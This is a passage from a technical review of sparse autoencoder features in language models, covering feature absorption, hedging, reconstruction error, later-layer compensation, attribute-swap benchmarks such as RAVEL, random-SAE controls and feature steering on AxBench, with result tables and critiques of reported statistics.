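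To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features activated. They counted a case as absorption if the feature with the largest ablation effect had a similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1 logit. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that met these criteria. Every language-model SAE they tested had some absorption. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and higher at low L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers.

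These rates are probably underestimates, since the test ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the letter direction. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids this limit by measuring how much of the probe direction each feature supplies instead of ablating the feature. It also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

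Like any inactive feature with a good decoder direction, the letter feature can still steer the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change a word's first letter by zeroing the old letter's feature and setting the new letter's feature to its usual value. This often worked with the best SAEs, but some words changed completely and others not at all. Edits also worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000. Absorption would produce both patterns, but the researchers did not test whether the unchanged words were the absorbed ones.

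### Feature hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts together. This happens because reconstructing two concepts imperfectly can give a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly.

The toy example above shows this if the SAE has only one feature for both concepts. A feature that represents only "starts with S" misses "short" completely, which gives an average squared error of 0.050. Tilting its direction towards "short" improves the reconstruction of "short" but slightly worsens that of other S words. The best direction is about $0.97\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.23\,\mathbf{f}_2$, which lowers the error to 0.038. This matches the trained toy SAE, where the specific concept's share was about a quarter of the general one's. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't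 prevent this, because the tilt never makes the feature fire on additional inputs.

The table below compares how each edit affects the two concepts. "Sun" stands for any other S word, and steering adds the decoder direction once, scaled to unit length.

| Feature edited | Ablation on "sun" | Ablation on "short" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal letter feature | S −1 | S −1 | S +1 |
| Letter feature, full absorption | S −1 | No change | S +1 |
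| "Short" feature, full absorption | No change | S −1, "short" −1 | S +0.71, "short" +0.71 |
| Hedged letter feature | S −0.95, "short" −0.22 | S −1.17, "short" −0.28 | S +0.97, "short" +0.23 |

Hedging makes both ablation and steering less selective. If two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one contains a negative amount of the other, so steering towards the first suppresses the second. A concept without its own feature can become a small component of many other features, so ablating any one of them will not remove it.

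To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose components along the new ones. In one case, the old feature that lost the largest component along a new feature for web page style sheets was a feature for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets and other files. Across SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was worst at 4,096 or fewer but never reached zero. Since absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, changing the width alone can't remove both problems.

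A heavy sparsity penalty can also merge related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider families such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as members. Suppose $k$ members are present at once. Giving each its own feature costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity penalty. A single fruit feature costs only $\lambda$, but misses what is specific to each member, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$, where $\alpha$ is the size of each specific part. The single feature is cheaper when

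$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1} .$$

This threshold was accurate to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call the merger absorption, but here the general feature replaces the specific ones. Ablating the general feature would affect the whole family, and steering with it could not single out apples.

### Signal that no feature contains

Even a large SAE's features miss some of the signal the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained when reconstructions replaced the activations, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them unchanged. The result rose from 91.5% with 768 features to 98.0% with 98,304.

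Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of this error, which suggests that SAEs systematically miss some directions. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens. As dictionaries grew, the part of the error that a linear function could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two Gemma models, so larger SAEs may never eliminate it. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts made the model's predictions worse roughly in proportion to their size.

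*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how part of a concept can end up in the SAE's reconstruction error. In one of its theoretical examples, two concepts that overlap heavily with others have true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE recovers them at 0.2 and 0. Ablating the first concept's feature and adding the error back leaves that concept in the model at a strength of 0.8. The second concept has no active feature to ablate. Steering with the first feature could still work if its decoder direction is accurate.

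### Compensation in later layers

Even if an SAE feature exactly matches one of the model's own directions, ablating it may change the output less than expected. In GPT-2, for example, when researchers ablated the attention heads that supply the name "Bob" in sentences about Alice and Bob, other heads contributed more. Researchers call this self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already at work before the ablation. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons from their value on the given statement ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the original answer:

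$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ counteracts the original signal, and does so more strongly as the signal grows. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold generally, because all the units were chosen for their link to words about truth and falsity.

Suppose a neuron directly adds 4 logits to the right answer, while a counterweight subtracts 3 in response. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the subtraction, so the right answer loses only 1 logit. This is the true effect of removing the signal, but an experimenter might conclude from it that the model barely uses the neuron, even though later layers respond to it strongly. Unlike redundancy, a counterweight also weakens steering. Increasing the signal by half would add 2 logits directly and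 subtract 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

Ahmad and colleagues also warn that zero ablation can do more than remove a signal. If a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero overshoots both the neutral value and the value for the false statement. This is less of a problem for an SAE feature that has a value of 5 when its concept is present and zero otherwise, because ablation sets it to the value it has without the concept. The experiments covered neurons and attention heads on one task, so it is still unclear how strongly counterweights oppose SAE features.

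Neighbouring layers often seem to oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was an exception. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing that output could make the next layer add something similar, which would weaken the effect of an ablation.

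This correction applies only to some directions. Many of the directions that contributed most to a layer's output had a response of about −1 in the next layer, which would completely cancel a small push along them. Others had a response of about +0.5, which would make the push 1.5 times as large. Two equally clean features could therefore have very different effects just because their directions differ. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction explains why steering often needs very large multiples of a feature's normal activation, but they did not test this on SAE features.

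### Separating the SAE's part from the model's

A useful first test removes the concept's direction from the full activation vector, without using the SAE. If this changes the behaviour far more than ablating the feature does, the SAE has probably divided or missed the concept. If neither has much effect, the model may have another route to the answer, later layers may compensate, or the model may not use the direction at all. The test depends on having a direction that later layers use. More specific tests can then narrow down the cause:

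| Cause | Origin | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | SAE | Ablate related features together | The group affects the whole concept, each feature only part of it |
| Absorption | SAE | Ablate other active features where the general one is silent | One specific feature has a large effect, which needs the general direction |
| Hedging | SAE | Add features and continue training | Old decoder directions lose components along the new ones |
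| Missing signal | Mainly SAE | Remove the concept's direction from the reconstruction error too | The behaviour changes further |
| Another route | Model | Remove the direction in several layers or positions | The behaviour changes only when all are removed |
| Compensation | Model | Hold later components at their original values during the ablation | The effect grows |

The origin of the missing signal is less certain than the others. SAEs can fail to learn concepts they could have represented, but part of the activation may also lack sparse structure.

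Another check is to retrain the SAE on the same language model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a method for comparing retrained SAEs for images. The method tries to reproduce the ablation of a feature from one SAE using the closest feature from another, a sum of up to eight features, or a weighted sum of all of them. If one feature in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second, the number of features depends on the training run as well as the model.

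Rankings of important features can also depend on training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces much of this instability to a few tokens with extremely large activations, on which a TopK SAE may use about 63 of its 64 active features. In the affected models, handling the dominant direction separately raised the overlap between lists of the 50 top-ranked features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem is not universal, since the two Gemma models tested already had overlaps of 87% and 92%.

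### Different dictionaries, different units

Even without such instability, SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations differently. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, but "blue" is spread over three. Ablating those three features removes the shape along with the colour, whereas ablating the single "blue" feature in the smaller dictionary removes only the colour.

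Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by inserting features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some features overlapped with existing ones and worsened the reconstruction unless the overlapping features were removed. Others improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. In one GPT-2 SAE, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

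Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are not necessarily simpler. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, and used it to break each direction down into about four components. A feature for Albert Einstein had components for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The components explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many features probably also contain something that the components do not capture.

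These results show that whether a single feature represents a concept depends on both the concept and the SAE's dictionary. One feature can control "blue" in one SAE while three control it in another trained on the same language model. Removing the concept's direction from the full activation has the same effect regardless of the dictionary, so that effect is a better basis for comparing SAEs than the number of features involved.

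## Swapping one attribute while leaving others alone

Ablation can break a behaviour without giving the experimenter control over it. A stricter test replaces one fact with another. If a set of features encodes which country a city is in, then setting them on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The new values come from a real prompt, so the edit avoids the extreme activations that strong steering can produce.

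### Cause and isolation

Suppose a "France" feature fires at 4 on "Paris" and a "Japan" feature fires at 5 on "Tokyo". The swap lowers the first from 4 to 0 and raises the second from 0 to 5, so it combines an ablation with a steering step of natural size. For a base prompt with activation $\mathbf{x}$, a source prompt with activation $\mathbf{x}'$ and a set $S$ of features to swap,

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in S} \big(f_j(\mathbf{x}') - f_j(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

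Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around such swaps. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For an attribute $A$ out of $K$, the benchmark measures

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ becomes the source's}), \qquad \text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P(\text{answer about } B \text{ stays the same}),$$

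and the combined score is the average of the two. Some extreme cases show how to read it:

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the intended attribute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Changes every attribute | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes the model answer nonsense | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAVEL measures disentanglement by its causal consequences, and a score well above 0.5 requires features that are both effective and selective. A score near 0.5 may mean that the edit did nothing. Because the score is an average of cause and isolation, it also doesn't show the balance between them. A cause of 0.9 with an isolation of 0.5 gives the same score as the reverse.

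A perfect score may be impossible for reasons unrelated to the SAE. If a model computes a city's language from its country, even a perfect edit to the country will also change the language, lowering the isolation score. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods they tried, as were latitude and longitude.

### SAE features, neurons and learned subspaces

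Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B using a 16,384-feature SAE trained on Wikipedia sentences. To choose the features for an attribute, they trained a sparse classifier to predict the attribute's value and kept the features with large weights.

The strongest competitor was distributed alignment search (DAS), which does not use a dictionary. It learns a small set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps everything that lies along them:

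$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = (I - W^{\top}W)\,\mathbf{x} + W^{\top}W\,\mathbf{x}' .$$

Training adjusts $W$ until the swap produces the desired answer. A multi-task version, MDAS, also trains $W$ to keep the other answers the same. Because MDAS optimises for exactly what the benchmark measures, it serves as a supervised ceiling for SAEs, which learn without labels.

On entities held out from training, the SAE scored 48.6 out of 100 and MDAS 60.1. Replacing the whole activation vector scored 40.5. Llama2-7B answers about 95% of the prompts correctly without any edit, so doing nothing would score roughly 48, about the same as the SAE. The results for cities show why:

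| Attribute to change | SAE: cause | SAE: isolation | MDAS: cause | MDAS: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

Editing the SAE features for country changed the country as intended but also changed other attributes. Editing the features for any of the other five attributes left the rest mostly alone, mainly because the edits had so little effect overall. Some of this weakness may come from the rule used to select features, which considers only how well they predict an attribute.

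Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed this weakness by choosing features according to their effects. They gave each feature a trainable number $m_j$ and mixed the two prompts' values:

$$f_j^{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(m_j/T)\big)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}) + \operatorname{sigmoid}(m_j/T)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}') .$$

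Training adjusts the $m_j$ so that the edited model gives the desired answers, and gradually lowers the temperature $T$. With $m_j = 1$, the source's share is 73% at $T = 1$ and over 99.99% at $T = 0.1$. By the end of training, the mask either swaps a feature completely or leaves it alone.

They used 40 cities for which GPT-2 small gave the correct country and continent, and trained one mask to change the country but not the continent, and another to do the opposite. They compared four published SAEs against neurons as a baseline and DAS as the ceiling. The table gives the results for changing the country at layer 1 and, for comparison, the combined score at layer 5.

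| Units swapped | Country changes | Continent stays | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95% | 51% | 73 | 70 |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71 | 73 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on outputs and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on outputs | 84% | 24% | 54 | 44 |
| Bloom's ReLU SAE | 49% | 36% | 43 | 64 |

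DAS shows that GPT-2 stores country and continent in nearly separate directions, but no SAE beat neurons by more than two points at separating them. Even the scores of about 70 probably overstate the separation. Chaudhary and Geiger counted 1,600 (40 × 40) possible swaps per attribute, which implies that many pairs of cities share a continent. For such a pair, the continent answer stays the same even if the edit replaces the entire activation vector. The country mask came close to doing that, swapping 89% of neurons at layer 1 and about 70% of the active features in OpenAI's SAE. Pairs on the same continent may therefore account for most of the neurons' 46%.

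Reconstruction error put the SAEs at a further disadvantage. Bloom's SAE at layer 1 lost about half of the model's knowledge of the cities before any swap. With one Apollo SAE at layer 1, the model answered 1% of the prompts correctly from the SAE's unedited reconstructions but gave the intended country 86% of the time after a swap, and these two results are hard to reconcile.

### Supervised dictionaries for the indirect-object task

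People chose the attributes used to describe a city, and a model may not treat them as separate variables. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, instead used a task for which earlier work had mapped the model's mechanism. As in the earlier Alice and Bob example, GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The computation depends on three attributes: the correct answer (the indirect object), the repeated name (the subject), and which of the two names comes first.

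Makelov and colleagues used labelled prompts to build a supervised dictionary with one feature for each value of each attribute. For Mary as indirect object, the feature is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{indirect object} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] .$$

Replacing Mary with Mike then means swapping one vector for the other, $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mike}}$. Each edit was judged by whether the model's next token matched the one it gave when the real activation from a prompt about Mike was inserted instead. Supervised edits matched more than 80% of the time, which sets a high standard for SAEs.

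For an SAE, a greedy search picked at most $k$ features to remove from the original activation or add from the Mike prompt, to get as close as possible to the real Mike activation. The features need not have recognisable meanings, and the search can pick different ones for each prompt. An SAE with one feature for each complete combination of names and positions could therefore pass by exchanging two features, even though this would overwrite all three attributes at once. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues also measured what share of the reconstruction an edit removes. If three perpendicular features of equal size each represent one attribute, removing one takes away a third of the reconstruction, whereas removing a combined feature takes away all of it.

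The supervised dictionary did better in the early results. ReLU SAEs trained on prompts from this task could change the position attribute, but changed the indirect object only slightly, even with six features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more features for a detectable effect, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

The follow-up paper *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) got better results by improving SAE training and choosing the sparsity penalty and training checkpoint that gave the most accurate edits. Gated SAEs then came close to the supervised dictionary while exchanging only two features. TopK SAEs with three active features did even better in most cases. The conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes both designs as competitive with supervised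 features. A related workshop paper is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*.

The successful swaps used specialised SAEs. These were trained for 2,000 passes over 20,000 prompts of a single sentence type, so nearly all the variation they had to represent came from the three attributes. A general SAE also has to use its features to represent everything else in the language.

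The edits were noticeably less accurate when Makelov and colleagues chose features by meaning, exchanging those whose activity best matched the old and new names instead of those the greedy search selected. The comparison somewhat favors the greedy search, however, because it can use the activation it is trying to reproduce.

An SAE can also lack features for an attribute that the model uses. At one attention head, the subject and indirect object names influenced the answer by similar amounts, but the SAEs learned clear features for the indirect object and few for the subject. The supervised features for the indirect object had slightly larger norms. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of these features from the activations before training, the SAEs learned more features for the subject, so a small difference in norm can determine whether an SAE learns features for an attribute.

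### Newer scores and what moves them

Most recent RAVEL results come from SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests. Scores for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B cluster around 0.7. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 over five training runs of one SAE design, with 0.698 for cause and 0.736 for isolation. This is clearly better than doing nothing, but about three in ten intended changes still fail.

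Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmark five times on a single Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but cause varied by 0.019. Because the combined score is the average of cause and isolation, isolation must have fallen by almost the same amount whenever cause rose. Huang and colleagues also found that swapping more dimensions generally raised cause and lowered isolation. This is a trade-off between the strength and selectivity of edits within one dictionary, not between clean and effective features.

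A swap can also use many features at once, so a high score does not require one feature per attribute. *C2R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces splitting and absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. This would make sense if the mask selects all the pieces of a split concept. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports that some designs match or exceed its scores only with more than 1,000 active features, where the mask can select from far more features.

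### SAEs with random parts

A trained mask that combines many features into an edit might succeed even if those features are meaningless. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or above. The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

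| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-feature probe | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing cannot distinguish learned features from random ones. The evidence for this comes mainly from the soft-frozen SAE, whose features are only partly random. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in almost any direction that training favours. For comparison, the letter feature in the absorption experiments had a similarity of about 0.6 with the direction for its letter.

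Swapping several features together increases the effect of their learned components relative to their random ones. If 25 equally active features share a learned component of 0.6, it adds up to 15, while their random components of 0.8 point in different directions and add up to only about $0.8 \times \sqrt{25} = 4$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any given concept, but the edit doesn't need such a close match. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a free component of 0.31, the score fell only to 0.68.

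The fully frozen versions are the better control. A random decoder scored 0.56, about a quarter of the way from the score for doing nothing to the trained SAE's 0.72. A random encoder scored 0.64, almost two-thirds of the way. Training therefore helps, but much less than a score of 0.72 suggests. It adds 0.16 to the score a mask achieves with random decoder directions, and 0.08 to the score a mask achieves with a random encoder.

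The soft-frozen and frozen decoders did about equally well on the probe, which uses only feature activations, but differed by 0.17 on RAVEL. Letting the decoder directions move improved the edits without making individual features better indicators of a concept.

Results from other layers and models are less informative. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so random versions could match them by changing almost nothing. The city's token may be the wrong place to edit that late in the network. In GPT-2, even the DAS score fell after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city to other tokens.

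The same caution applies to the GPT-2 results, because Chaudhary and Geiger also used trained masks but had no random SAE for comparison. Makelov and colleagues included a random SAE, which performed much worse than an ordinary SAE trained on the same task. It did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text, which suggests that the general-text SAEs offered little useful control over this task.

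The two controls probably give different results because they differ in how many features an edit can use. A few random directions can rarely produce a specific change, but a mask can combine any number of them. Hoang and colleagues' search for country features, for example, selected thousands. Capping the number of swapped features on RAVEL would show whether trained SAEs have a larger advantage there too.

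## Steering strength and how features are chosen

A swap takes its new values from a real prompt, but steering usually has no such source. To make a chatbot mention dinosaurs in every answer, someone must choose a feature and decide how strongly to activate it. These choices matter so much that researchers using the same family of published SAEs have reached opposite conclusions about whether features are useful for steering.

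### Scoring a steered response

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced the benchmark at the centre of this dispute. The model receives an ordinary instruction while the experimenter steers it towards an unrelated concept. Another language model then judges the response, giving a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), whether it still addresses the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

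$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, published rated responses from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, including these four:

| Feature label | Instruction | Steered response | $C$ | $I$ | $F$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
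| Formula 1 | Give a verse of a Rick Astley song | Invented lyrics about pole position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | Suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Make holidays more eco-friendly | Sensible advice about shoes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For the alcohol feature, the calculation is $3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5$. An ordinary average would give the guide to Beijing a 1, even though it doesn't answer the question. The concept rating measures causal effectiveness. The other two ratings are only a rough check on selectivity, because a fluent, on-topic response can still contain errors that the steering introduced.

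Weak steering usually leaves $C$ at 0, while very strong steering makes the model repeat itself, which reduces $F$ to 0. The score therefore peaks at some intermediate strength. Experimenters try a range of strengths on some of the instructions, choose the one that scores best, and report its score on the rest. This score does not measure how much steering the feature needed.

The steering coefficient needed varies between features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) defines a feature's steerability as the smallest coefficient that produces a fixed improvement in behaviour, and predicts it from the decoder directions before any steering. A feature with many close neighbours, meaning features with similar decoder directions, needs a smaller coefficient than an isolated one. The proposed reason is that steering with one feature always affects others too. If ten other features have a cosine similarity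 of 0.5 with the chosen one, a push of 10 along its decoder direction also moves the activation by 5 along each of theirs. Some features may be easy to steer with because the push is less selective. But if the neighbours are pieces of one split concept, moving them all may be what the experimenter wants.

### Simple baselines against SAE features

AxBench takes its concepts from SAEs. Each concept is the automatically written description of one feature, and the SAE method steers by amplifying that feature. Wu and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on Gemma-2 models:

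| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights on examples of the concept | 0.615 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Amplifies the feature with the matching description | 0.165 |

DiffMean scored higher than the SAE, although it needs only labelled examples and a subtraction. Prompting is a demanding comparison because developers train chat models to follow instructions, but the SAE's score of 0.165 out of 2 is low even without that comparison.

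Wu and colleagues tried to improve steering by picking a better feature for each concept. Their method, SAE-A, uses labelled examples to find the feature whose activations best detect the concept. This improved detection but not steering. On Gemma-2-9B, SAE-A's steering scores were 0.186 at layer 20 and 0.143 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the original features. The earlier comparison of silent, unread and working features also showed that good detection does not guarantee an effect.

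ReFT-r1, another method in the comparison, also steers along a single direction, which it learns from labelled examples. It scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the same two layers, so adding one vector can work much better than the SAE result suggests. ReFT-r1 trains its direction partly on the text that the steered model should produce, whereas DiffMean uses only activations. This probably explains much of the difference in their scores. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's low score partly to the automatic descriptions, which may name the wrong concept.

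### Ninety SAEs, ranked twice

Wang and colleagues used the 90 SAEs mentioned in the introduction to test whether training SAEs with clearer features would improve steering. They trained one SAE for every combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 50 to 820. All had about 16,000 features and took the residual stream at a middle layer as input.

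For each SAE, Wang and colleagues computed an automated interpretability score from 1,000 features and a steering score from 100 of those features, using AxBench's ratings. Across SAEs, the rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). The table shows the correlation by sparsity. Its last column shows the correlation when they kept only the features they expected to steer well.

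| SAEs | Number | Correlation, all features | 95% interval | Correlation, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.08 |
| L0 ≈ 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 | 0.25 |
| L0 ≈ 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 | 0.29 |
| L0 ≈ 160 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 | 0.12 |
| L0 ≈ 320 | 15 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 | 0.12 |
| L0 ≈ 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 | −0.18 |
| L0 ≈ 820 | 15 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 | 0.01 |

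At an L0 of about 50, the two rankings agree on roughly 77% of pairs. At an L0 of 160 and above, the data are compatible with no link between them. The two negative values are too uncertain to be evidence of a trade-off.

These groups are also not fully controlled. The 15 SAEs at each sparsity level cover three language models as well as five architectures, although Wang and colleagues describe the groups as matching on everything except one design choice. If one model were easier both to describe and to steer, it would raise the correlation in every group. Within single models the correlations were 0.22, 0.46 and 0.31, so differences between models do not fully explain the correlation. Four of the five architectures had correlations between 0.32 and 0.42, while Gated SAEs had −0.20, which is not distinguishable from zero.

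Part of the positive correlation may come from the labels. The steering test checks whether the output contains the concept named in a feature's description. An SAE whose features are hard to describe will have more wrong descriptions, so the judge will more often look for the wrong concept. This lowers the SAE's steering score even if its features have strong and consistent effects. The true correlation between clear meanings and effects could therefore be weaker than 0.298. However, it could also be stronger, because the steering scores are noisy and noise moves correlations towards zero.

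### Selecting features that change the model's confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the weak link arose because many features hardly steer at all. To find those that do, they amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. In the version that worked best, confidence depends only on the largest next-token probability:

$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{original}} .$$

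If amplifying a feature raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $\Delta C$ is −0.59. If the probability drops to 0.1, $\Delta C$ is +1.61. A large positive or negative value means that the feature has a substantial effect, but not that the effect matches the feature's description. The method therefore uses $\Delta C$ to propose groups of features, steers with each group and keeps the best group for each SAE.

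The conference version of the paper gives these average steering scores. The output score is an earlier selection method from Arad and colleagues.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Confidence change | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues report that selecting features by confidence improves on selecting them by output score by an average of 52.52%, but the averages in the table imply only about 30%. The larger number seems to come from subtracting one percentage gain from another when both are relative to the score without selection. In the paper's chart, selecting by confidence improves on no selection by 146%, 133% and 104% in the three models, and selecting by output score improves on it by 75%, 70% and 80%. The differences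 average 52.52 percentage points, which is not the same as a 52.52% gain over selecting by output score.

The new method also did worse than the output score in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. For Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.143, compared with 0.389 for the output score. Picking the best of several groups by their steering scores favours groups that scored well by chance, so even the 30% may be somewhat too high.

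In their October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues claim that interpretability stops mattering, or even becomes harmful, among the features that steer best. Their evidence was a correlation of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score from feature selection, but the 95% interval (−0.20 to 0.07) included zero. Percentage gain is also misleading here. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the other.

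The conference version corrects this by using the steering score after selection. The correlation is then slightly positive, at 0.082, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. The TopK SAEs are the only subgroup with a correlation clearly different from zero, and it is positive (0.47). So there is no good evidence that clearer features steer worse.

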